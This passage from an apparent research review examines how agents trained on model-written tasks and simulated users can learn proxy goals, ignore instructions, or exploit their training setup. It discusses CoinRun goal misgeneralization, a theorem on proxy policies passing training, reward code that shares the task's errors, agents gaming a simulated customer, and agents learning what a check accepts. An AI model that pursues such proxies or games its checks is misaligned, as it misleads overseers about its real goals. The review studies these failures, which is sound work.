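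### Obstacle courses need to suit the robot

Eurekaverse uses a language model to rewrite obstacle courses as a four-legged robot improves. Liang and colleagues compared it with training on human-designed courses, which they note had relatively few distinct terrains. The robot trained on those courses learned quickly but then stopped improving, nearly two goals behind the one trained with Eurekaverse. Because this compares a large, changing set of courses with a small, fixed one, it does not show that a model designs more varied courses than people would if both wrote the same number.

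Liang and colleagues also trained robots with parts of the method removed. All of these versions did worse than the full system on the 20 test courses:

- **Initial courses only.** The robot trained throughout on the first set, which GPT-4o wrote without knowing what the robot could do.
- **Final courses only.** The robot trained from the start on the last set, which the model had written for a robot with more skills.
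- **The single example only.** The robot trained on the one human-written course from the prompt, and learned to handle only some of the test obstacles.
- **Diversity only.** The model saw its earlier courses and tried to make each new one as different as possible, without information about the robot.
- **No feedback.** The model made the courses harder every round, whatever the results. The robot improved at first, then got worse as the courses stopped matching its abilities.

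Courses with randomly placed ramps and boxes varied widely but did not improve the robot's score. The single-example version supports the idea that narrow training limits skill, and this diversity-only version suggests that tasks also have to match what the learner can do. Neither result isolates the effect of resemblance, because the difficulty and number of courses also changed.

### Generated and existing tasks for language models

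In coding, model-written problems have helped more than a larger supply of existing ones. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* that going from 25,000 to 81,000 existing problems brought little improvement. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 model-written problems to the original 25,000 gave better results than the 81,000 existing problems on most measures of coding skill.

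Many of these generated problems were made similar on purpose, to help the learner reach problems it could not yet solve. Starting from a piece of code, a model wrote a problem, checked how often another copy of itself solved it, and then wrote an easier or harder version, repeating this for six rounds. In one example, the first problem is to count the ways dice can add up to a total, and the next version limits the number of dice.

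Sancaktar and colleagues compared problems based on solutions to existing exercises with problems based on random pieces of public code. The problems based on random code were more varied, and models trained on them solved more coding problems, even though the researchers had matched the two sets for difficulty.

Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference between generated and existing environments. In their main experiments, the agent's weights stayed fixed. A model wrote lessons from attempts in the training environments, and the agent could read them when it faced new tasks. On software repair, the agent succeeded 49.9 percent of the time with lessons from existing environments and 50.1 percent with lessons from generated ones. The rates were 62.4 and 62.6 percent for household tasks described in text, and 38.5 and 39.6 percent for web tasks. None of these gaps is clearly larger than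 the variation between runs.

With 300 software-repair environments, the existing ones had a small lead, 52.1 to 50.4 percent, and both scores were levelling off. The best result, 54.8 percent, came from existing environments that a model had modified. The model changed the starting state or the rules of interaction based on where the agent failed, but kept the original task and its test for success.

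Changing a task's starting state changes its content, and He and colleagues found that random changes of content brought little benefit. Such changes may help more when someone chooses them to correct a particular weakness. Huang and colleagues' results cannot confirm this, because their system changed the rules as well as the starting state.

### When more environments did not help

Researchers disagree most clearly about whether more environments are better. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on 200 visual environments and on 30 of them, selected to cover all 72 abilities, with the same amount of training for each set. Training on the 30 improved scores by an average of 95.6 percent over the untrained model, compared with 43.4 percent for all 200. These averages include tests on environments from the training sets. The table gives the smaller model's results on environments it had not seen.

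| Training set | Single-turn success | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 drawn at random, spread evenly over the categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected for abilities, low similarity and low conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 41 selected without a penalty for similarity | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| 34 selected without a penalty for conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

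Without the penalty for similarity, the selection procedure needed 41 environments to cover the same abilities, and the agent did worse. This would be expected if similar environments use up training time without adding much.

Conflict between environments mattered even more. Two environments conflict when changes that improve the agent in one make it worse in the other. Without the penalty for conflict, the agent's multi-turn score fell below that of the untrained model. So a varied set of environments can still be poor for training.

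Conflict may have been lower for He and colleagues because their agents worked with text. When Zhu and colleagues converted a set of their environments to text, agents trained on the whole set scored 1.3 percent lower than agents trained separately on each environment. With images, the loss was 10.7 percent. Training time may also explain part of the disagreement. Dividing a fixed amount among 200 environments leaves little for each, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have received enough.

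The models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. He and colleagues measured their exponents for variety on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion, and Sancaktar and colleagues went up to 32 billion. Huang and colleagues used larger commercial models but did not retrain them, and their one reinforcement-learning experiment, on a model with 8 billion parameters, did not include generated environments. A larger model's training may already cover many of the worlds that were new to these agents, in which case a new repository would improve it less. He and colleagues warn that their exponents may change for larger models.

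## How can a narrow set of tasks tie an agent's goal to an incidental feature?

An agent can learn to pursue an incidental feature if that feature accompanies reward in nearly all its training tasks. Pursuing the feature then earns almost as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, so training does little to separate the two. The best-known case, CoinRun, predates model-written tasks, and the researchers deliberately kept the feature constant.

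### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in the game CoinRun, where the only reward came from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so running right, reaching the wall and reaching the coin all earned the same reward. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agents kept running to the right-hand end.

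The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2 percent prevents the failure, which slightly overstates the original result.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes because the coin is in the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A script that chose at random between jumping and moving right got it in 55.5 percent. The researchers attributed the agent's small lead to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin just behind it. The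 paper promotes a company's proprietary remedy, but these results are for an ordinary agent trained without it.

The training levels alone do not show which proxy goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether their agents had learned to reach it or just to go right. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent had therefore learned to go right even though the estimates that guided its training were tied to reaching the wall.

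### When can a proxy goal pass training?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the problem in a theorem. They scale returns from 0 to 1 and classify tasks by comparing the intended goal with a proxy. In a non-distinguishing task, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing task, at least one policy that is best for the proxy earns a return on the intended goal that is more than a margin C below the best possible. If the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while a maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

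Training seldom finds the best policy, so the theorem includes a tolerance, ε. Training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training tasks that are distinguishing, and suppose all the others are non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every task.

The proof constructs such a policy:

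1. In every task, the policy does what is best for the proxy. In distinguishing tasks, it does so in a way that costs more than C under the intended goal.
2. In non-distinguishing tasks it loses nothing, because what is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.
3. In distinguishing tasks it loses at most 1, because all returns lie between 0 and 1.
4. Its average loss is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α, which is no more than ε.

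If the share of distinguishing tasks rises to β after training, the same policy loses more than βC on average. An agent could look nearly perfect in training and fail on almost every task afterwards if α is close to 0 and both β and C are close to 1.

The margin also affects how many distinguishing tasks a training set needs. The policy in the proof loses more than αC in training, so it fails once αC reaches ε. If pursuing the proxy loses only a tenth of the return in each distinguishing task, ruling out this policy takes about ten times as many of these tasks as when it loses all of the return. Even then, a policy that pursues the proxy in only some of the distinguishing tasks might pass.

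The theorem shows that failure is possible but does not establish how likely it is. A policy that pursues the intended goal always passes too, and the theorem does not establish which of the two training will find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions rather than others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma, which also shows only that training in an environment that fits several goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

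### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, using levels that a program drew at random. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, and included 0 and 100 percent for comparison.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which agents stopped going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
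| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |

Below these shares, the agents were still competent. They did well in levels where the two goals agree, but in levels where the goals differ, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the large improvement in CoinRun, at 2 percent, falls between them. So no single percentage is safe for every set of tasks. The threshold also depends on the training method, since methods that choose levels by regret worked with smaller percentages.

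Whether an agent's goal becomes tied to an incidental feature also depends on how prominent the feature is. The agent sees the dish world as several layers, each a grid of zeros and ones. In the main experiment, six layers marked the position of the dish and only one marked the cheese. When each had one layer, agents did fairly well even if only a small share of levels distinguished the two. Adding layers for the dish made the failure much more common.

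Longer training helped a little. In the dish world, agents trained with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels gradually stopped going wrong when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the best possible one and so reduce the tolerance. The benefit was smaller when the share of distinguishing levels was lower, even with 1.5 billion steps.

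A distinguishing level may also need to differ a good deal from the usual ones. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was placed randomly within a region around one corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. An agent can do well in such mazes by going to the corner first and then looking around, so moving the cheese a few squares does little to discourage this strategy.

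### A thousand green bridges

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 bridge tasks written by a language model. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the finish and 0 if it falls or stops anywhere else. In 990 tasks, the finish is the only green platform. In the other 10, the finish is grey and a green platform stands on a side branch.

A policy that always finds the green platform and stops there scores 1 on each of 990 tasks and 0 on each of the 10 distinguishing tasks, which are 1 percent of the total. Its average is 0.99 and the best possible average is 1, so it passes if the tolerance is 0.01 or more.

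That is a small margin of error for a difficult task. A second agent might seek the finish, whatever its colour, but fall off 2 percent of the bridges. It would average 0.98, and a developer who kept the higher-scoring agent would keep the one with the wrong goal. Testing both agents on new tasks from the same generator would not help, because about 99 percent of those tasks would also have a green finish. If the agent that seeks green later worked where half the bridges had a green platform on a side branch, its average would fall to 0.5.

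Drawing 100,000 tasks from the same generator would give about 1,000 distinguishing tasks instead of 10, but they would still be 1 percent of the total, and the green-seeking policy would still average 0.99. The larger number could help in a way the theorem does not cover, because an agent might memorise 10 exceptions and keep seeking green everywhere else, but 1,000 would be harder to memorise.

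The grid-world experiments suggest that this benefit is limited. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels throughout training, about 1.6 million over 200 million steps by their published settings. When 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, an agent in the corner world would have met around 16,000 of them, and agents there still went wrong.

Mode collapse could produce such a lopsided set. Suppose the bridge is the only green platform in 90 percent of a base model's tasks, and all the bridges are equally useful. If preference tuning squares the shares, as in the earlier calculation, they become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, and the share of distinguishing tasks falls from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. In two of the three grid worlds, a drop of that size would make the difference between agents learning the intended goal and failing to learn it.

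### Can the agent see the feature?

A feature cannot become an agent's goal if the agent has no information about it. The colour of a platform could affect the robot in OMNI-EPIC, which has a camera, but not the one in Eurekaverse, which has none.

An agent may not see what a person sees in the same environment. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because they had learned the colour rather than the shape. But in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the system shrank each image before the agent received it, which made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time and gems only about 20 percent of the time.

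Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both shapes were visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. The researchers attribute this to how computers store images, in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow object through either channel. If it relies on the green channel, it will also detect a green line, which an agent relying on red will overlook. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary, and could change when the researchers repeated the training with only a different random seed.

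So "seeks green" may not be exactly what the agent in the bridge example has learned. If it relies on the green channel alone, it might also head for yellow or white platforms, which have high green values too. A developer who tested it only with green platforms on side branches would miss this, and a second training run could produce an agent with a different weakness.

### Is the feature easier to learn than the goal?

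Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Keys are an example of the second kind. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting a key was nearly always a step towards reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

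Which features count as simple depends on the network and on how the environment presents them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then had them choose between pairs of other objects. These agents generally followed shape more than colour, although the yellow-gem experiment had suggested the opposite. Crosses attracted them most and the colour black least. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of network they used, so it may not hold for other agents.

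An agent may not learn to rely on an incidental feature even when that feature correlates perfectly with a behaviour. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one type.

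One cue was a line that looked like a reference to a web index. After training with this cue on the factual questions, the agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of school mathematics problems that carried the cue, and on 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. Training with cues that suggested programming on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect on how often the agent used code for factual questions. The agent had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics. Yang and colleagues infer that the shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well.

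The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the researchers attached the programming cues to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. These agents learned a habit of using a tool rather than a goal, but the result suggests that a language-model agent will not tie its behavior to every feature that happens to accompany reward. Such an agent might be more likely to tie its goal to a green platform than to a grey one, since green often means "go" or "safe" in the text and images the model learned from.

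### Does stating the goal overrule the feature?

Many agents receive their goal in words, such as "reach the finish, whatever its colour", but they have to learn to act on those words. If the scene already shows an agent what to do, it can ignore the instruction and do almost as well in training.

*APT* (2026) derives a bound for robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. If the scene v leaves little uncertainty about the instruction ℓ, so that the conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) is at most δ, then the best policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss at most δ higher than the best policy that uses it. The bound resembles the theorem on proxy goals, with δ in place of the share of distinguishing tasks. If all 1,000 bridge tasks came with the same instruction, the uncertainty would be zero, and a policy that imitated correct crossings could ignore the instruction without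 increasing its training loss.

Experiments with robots support this. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark without showing it any instructions. In three groups, each scene has only one task, and the policy succeeded 86.0 to 99.6 percent of the time. In the fourth, several tasks share a scene, and the policy succeeded only 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for a policy that received the instructions.

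These results show that a policy can do without instructions, but they don't show that a policy will ignore instructions it receives. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a direct test, which kept the scene but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there. When the policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had trained on scenes that several tasks share, it followed the new instruction 97 percent of the time. When it had trained on scenes whose layout revealed the task, it followed the new instruction at most 1 percent of the time and otherwise nearly always carried out the scene's usual task.

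A second policy, π0.5, was less extreme. When the layout was enough to identify the usual task, it did what the new instruction asked in 28 percent of cases, the usual task in 30 percent, and neither in 42 percent. The same training data can therefore make one policy ignore its instructions while another is influenced by both the instruction and the scene.

The researchers also tried, without success, to create the problem from scratch. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the square alone was enough to identify the task. The trained policy still followed a conflicting instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a policy trained without the squares. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to use instructions before this training began. Following the instructions already fitted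 the data, so relying on the squares would not have improved the fit.

This is the best evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which any feature that always accompanies success becomes a goal. It also suggests that language-model agents may be less vulnerable than the grid-world agents, because they can already follow instructions well when training begins. This ability does not fully protect them, since Yang and colleagues' agents were language models and each problem stated plainly what they had to work out.

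An agent can also respond to an instruction and still depend on an incidental feature. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that when the instruction changed, policies in the π family moved to where the requested object had stood in training. They had tied the instruction to that location rather than to the object.

### When the same model writes the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing tasks, but they acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption is harder to defend when a language model writes both the world and the reward. A model that nearly always makes the finish green may also write reward code that measures the distance to the green platform. This code would be correct in 990 of the bridge tasks but would reward the agent for going to the wrong place in the other 10.

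Suppose the reward code has this error in 6 of those 10 tasks. The green-seeking policy now earns a reward of 1 in 996 tasks, for an average of 0.996, while a policy that seeks the real finish earns it in 994, for an average of 0.994. Because green-seeking gets the higher average reward, more training would strengthen it. This happens whenever the error affects more than half of the tasks that distinguish the two policies.

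Strictly speaking, this would no longer be goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues use that term only for agents that score poorly on the reward because they pursue something else, whereas this agent pursues what the code rewards. The developer would see the same behaviour, but adding more tasks with the same faulty code would make it worse.

A separate success check, like the one in OMNI-EPIC, should catch such errors. It will miss them if the same model writes it and looks for the same green platform. No study described here measures how often reward code and success code share a mistake, but research on related uses of language models gives some reason for concern:

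- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges share errors about as often when they come from different providers as when they come from the same one.
- *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that program tests written by language models concentrate on mistakes typical of language models and miss many that people make.

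The first two findings conflict on how much a developer would gain by having another company's model write the check. The third is only a loose analogy, because a model-written check might catch the errors that models usually make in code but miss a way of succeeding by accident that no model tends to anticipate.

Even a correct check is limited, because it usually examines only the outcome. In the experiment with the web-index cue, the agent solved 83.0 percent of the school mathematics problems with the cue and 84.4 percent without it. It could search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a check on final answers would have shown almost nothing unusual. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds that, more generally, an agent may learn to predict what a check will accept rather than to do what the check is supposed to measure, even if the check is right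 throughout training.

### One agent in one world

OMNI-EPIC's specialists are an extreme case, because each trains in a single environment. If the finish in that environment is always grey, straight ahead and 20 metres away, all three features are present whenever the agent is rewarded for reaching it. The share of tasks that distinguish these features from the intended goal is then zero, which is within any tolerance. Some environments place objects at random in each episode, which breaks the link between reward and position but not between reward and colour.

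Most specialists also inherit a policy from an agent that mastered a similar task, and a proxy goal could come with it. Brown and Young trained some of their agents in two stages, with a different target object in each. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second object. In a chain of tasks that all have a green finish, the preference for green might therefore grow at each step, while the features that vary have less influence. This is an extrapolation from two stages in one kind of maze, with one training run per sequence.

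A single environment may be too narrow to produce goal misgeneralization at all. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition, because an agent needs robust skills before it can use them for the wrong purpose. Without variety, agents tend to memorise a sequence of actions. A robot that has only learned to drive forward for 20 metres would fall off a bridge with a bend in it, whatever the colour of the finish. CoinRun's levels, by contrast, were varied enough to teach robust skills.

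## Has this happened to agents trained on model-written tasks?

Agents do pick up habits that work only in the model-written environments they trained in. The best evidence comes from agents trained with a simulated user, a language model playing a customer or a person who wants help. No study described here shows that such an agent learned a wrong goal, but none tested for one directly. They measured success or preference, and a poor result in a new setting has several possible causes.

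The agent may lack a skill that the new setting requires, it may repeat a habit that worked in training but no longer works, or it may competently pursue a proxy goal. Only the last of these would be goal misgeneralization.

### What the founding systems leave open

None of the founding systems was tested for a wrongly learned goal. Voyager does not train a policy, so it has none that a narrow set of tasks could misdirect. GenSim's agents might depend on incidental features of the demonstrations they imitate, and OMNI-EPIC's specialists might depend on incidental features of the one environment in which each trains. In OMNI-EPIC, a robot would have counted as successful even if it drove to the far platform because the platform was grey.

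Eurekaverse and Dreaming in Code come closer, because each trains one agent on many environments. But both systems point out the goal to the agent, so their results measure only the agent's skill at reaching it.

### A customer at two temperatures

In some newer environments, a model writes the database and tools in advance, and another model improvises the customer's replies during each attempt. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as part of the environment's rules, because the user's reply determines what the agent faces next. A simulated user who always reacts the same way therefore makes the environment more homogeneous, even if the tasks differ. The interpreter that can enforce the database's rules does not check whether the simulated customer behaves like a person.

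In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how a predictable customer affects an agent. They used language models to write more than 2,000 business environments, each with a company policy, a database that enforces it, and tools for reading and changing records. In one, a flight that costs over $1,000 needs a manager's approval. A model filled each database with cases close to a limit, and other models then explored it to find a request the agent could fulfil.

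DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer, but the reward depends on the final database. A program compares it with the correct one and counts the rows that differ, so an agent cannot earn the full reward by persuading the customer to say that all is well.

The researchers trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen-32B on the same subset of tasks. The model playing the customer ran at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy, which made it nearly deterministic, and 1.0 for the other. They tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks written by people, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

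- In training, the agent with the predictable customer earned more reward and improved faster.
- With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, this agent's scores stayed high throughout.
- With GPT-4.1, its scores rose at first and then fell. On the retail tasks they peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply.
- The agent with the more random customer held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other.

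The agent's score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed steady, so a general loss of skill is unlikely. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to exploit the simulator, for instance by phrasing questions in ways that draw extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. They infer this from the curves and do not identify any phrase that had this effect. Such a habit would be specific to that one simulated customer.

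A proxy goal would also fit the curves. Conversations usually end when the simulated customer signals satisfaction, and in successful training attempts the database is usually correct by then. An agent that aimed to satisfy the customer might do well when DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer and fail with a customer who is satisfied at other moments. Success rates cannot distinguish this agent from one that merely asks its questions in the wrong way.

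The difference between the two temperatures also has other possible explanations. The agent with the more random customer had earned less reward by any given step, so it may have been at an earlier point on the same path and might have declined later. A temperature of 1.0 can also make the customer more error-prone, which changes the task's difficulty as well as its variety.

The experiment shows how easily a developer could miss the problem. In *LOGIGEN*'s main result, training raised success on τ²-Bench from 40.7 to 79.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, so the score is little evidence of how well the agent handles other customers.

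### Simulator collapse

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, trace such failures to mode collapse in the model that plays the user. The simulated user keeps giving its most typical reaction, and the agent settles on a few strategies that exploit that reaction. These strategies work poorly with other simulators and with real people. The researchers call this simulator collapse and give a theoretical account of it.

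The sharpening formula for preference tuning shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 70 percent of real customers give their order number when an agent asks for it, and 30 percent need the question rephrased. If tuning raises these shares to the fourth power, they become 97 and 3 percent of simulated customers after rescaling. An agent that can handle only the first group succeeds with 97 percent of simulated customers but 70 percent of real ones. Learning to handle the second group would raise its success rate by only 3 points in training, but by 30 points with real customers.

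If the agent makes eight attempts at a task and the customer's type varies independently between attempts, there is a 77 percent chance that it never meets a customer of the rare kind. With the real shares of customer types, the chance would be 6 percent.

Yu and colleagues tested two ways to make the simulator's behaviour more varied. The first was Verbalized Sampling, which reduces repetition by having a model list several possible replies with their probabilities. The second was to train the agent alongside a population of simulators that also learned. The tests covered persuasion, customer service on τ²-bench, and cooperation on CooperBench. Compared with training on a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised the agent's success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9 percent, and the population raised it by up to 14 percent. A study with real users found a similar gain.

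The Verbalized Sampling result is useful because the method widens a simulator's behaviour without training a new simulator. If narrow behaviour were harmless, this should have made little difference. But a simulated user that gives less typical replies may also be more demanding, so the result does not completely isolate the effect of variety. The figures are also the largest gains, and the typical gain may be smaller.

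The agents trained with more varied simulators also kept a wider range of strategies. This suggests that the usual loss comes from habit. A persuader that has found one appeal that works on its simulator may still be trying to persuade but have no other appeal to use.

A simulated user can also hide a missing skill. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a blog post by a co-author of the simulator-collapse study, gives the example of a model being trained as a tutor. If the model playing the student can already prove the theorem, any explanation appears to work, so training gives the tutor no incentive to explain well. This is a thought experiment, but the failure it describes would persist even with more varied students if they all already knew the answer.

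### Replacing the training user

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a user simulator to behave more like real people. They trained it on human conversations and rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as leaving a preference unstated or changing the requirements partway through. They then used the same reinforcement-learning method to train two agents, one with this simulator as the user and the other with GPT-5.5.

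The tests covered eight environments, with nine other models playing the user. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 and the one trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5. The MIMESIS agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

The agent trained on GPT-5.5 fell 4.3 points behind when GPT-5.6 played the user, a wider gap than with six of the other eight simulators. A habit fitted to GPT-5.5 should do the least harm with a similar user, so unless the two GPT models play users very differently, the shortfall looks more like a missing skill than a habit tied to one simulator.

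Another measurement by Phan and colleagues suggests that the missing skill was drawing out information the user hadn't given. They kept the agent fixed and changed only the user. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with real people, but in 82.4 to 84.4 percent when leading commercial models played the user. Simulated users state what they want clearly and cooperate, so an agent that trains with them gets little practice at this skill.

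This doesn't establish that homogeneity caused the shortfall, because MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in realism and difficulty as well as variety. The comparison has no score for an untrained agent, so training with GPT-5.5 may have harmed the agent or just helped it less. The agreement among nine test users is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine were used to test the same two training conditions, and one lucky training run would raise the scores with all of them.

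Suh and colleagues ran a similar comparison and then brought in real people. They trained copies of a small model with different simulated users, while two other language models scored every conversation. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to act as a user. The other was the same model, further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The table gives the average scores out of 100, including scores with a third simulator that wasn't used to train either assistant.

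| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With an unfamiliar user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants scored almost the same when tested with the role-playing user, but nearly 10 points apart with the unfamiliar one. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have missed this gap. With the unfamiliar user, the assistant trained with the role-playing user still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, so part of what it learned was general.

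In one study, 283 people worked with the assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1 percent.

The scoring models may explain some of this. An assistant can learn to score well in ways that people don't value. Participants often described the assistant trained with the role-playing user as stiff and heavy on bullet points, and it may have learned that style because the scoring models rewarded it. But the other assistant was trained with the same scoring models, so those models alone cannot explain why people preferred it.

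A general loss of ability is also unlikely. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the two trained assistants differed most on creative writing and role play, and did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on open-ended requests depends more on how the assistant responds to the user over several turns. The pattern is consistent with an assistant that has not learned to interact well, because of either a habit or a missing skill.

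Larger role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants, but larger simulators based on real messages did. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason. They scored how closely simulated messages matched human ones in vocabulary, grammar and similar properties, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell from 0.59 to 0.51 as Gemma models instructed to play users grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, but rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for models trained on real conversations. They also report that simulators trained on real conversations led to better assistants than instructed ones did.

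### Results that point the other way

An agent trained with one user simulator can also improve with others. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) describes a method for training conversational agents with a single simulator. The researchers tested the agents with six simulators, some much stricter than others. The agents improved with all six, and their two measures of success rose by 13 to 16 percent on average.

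This shows that at least some of what the agents learned wasn't specific to their training user. They may still have partly fit that user, because Suh and colleagues' assistants also improved with every user, yet one of them lagged far behind with unfamiliar users.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found that training with more difficult users does not necessarily produce better agents. They replaced randomly chosen sentences in a simulated customer's replies with a note that the words were inaudible. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 41.2 percent when each sentence had a 40 percent chance of being replaced. An agent trained with replies degraded in this way did no better under the same conditions, at 39.2 percent. On booking tasks, the two agents scored about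 the same, at 74.6 and 74.8 percent.

This makes it less likely that difficulty alone explains the advantage of MIMESIS. But removing sentences at random does not widen the range of things a customer does, so the experiment provides little evidence about homogeneity. Training with incomplete replies became more useful on the booking tasks when Bao and colleagues gave agents credit for individual turns instead of whole conversations.

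Their smaller, exploratory experiment conflicts with *LOGIGEN* on how agents become fitted to a simulator during training. They trained two agents, each with a different model playing the customer. After four passes through the training data, each agent had an advantage with its own simulator, of 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. In *LOGIGEN*, the dependence on one simulated customer became apparent only later in training.

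Chance may explain some of this disagreement. On the booking tasks, three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. MIMESIS's average advantage of 3.4 points is smaller, although its tasks and training method were different. The sharp decline in one *LOGIGEN* run would also be more convincing if it recurred in several runs.

### When the writer and the solver share a mistake

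In the studies of simulated users, the model mainly plays a person. *False Frontiers* (Khamis, 2026) examines a system in which the model also writes the tasks and supplies the answers. One model reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and an agent then searches for the answer. The training signal improves when their answers agree, even if both are wrong.

Khamis compared the answers with the source documents after each round of training. The two models increasingly agreed on the same errors. The training signal kept improving while the share of correct answers stalled or fell.

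Training rewarded such an agent for agreement, so although it may seem to have learned to seek agreement instead of truth, the fault is in the reward. Learning a wrong goal from a correct reward is a different problem with a different remedy, since a more varied set of questions would not correct the answers.

One of Khamis's experiments supports this reading. When the feedback came from a model that had not trained on the questions' source documents, false agreement fell from 6.1 to 0.4 percent for the smaller of two models and from 8.8 to 0.1 percent for the larger. The questions were identical, so greater variety cannot explain the improvement.

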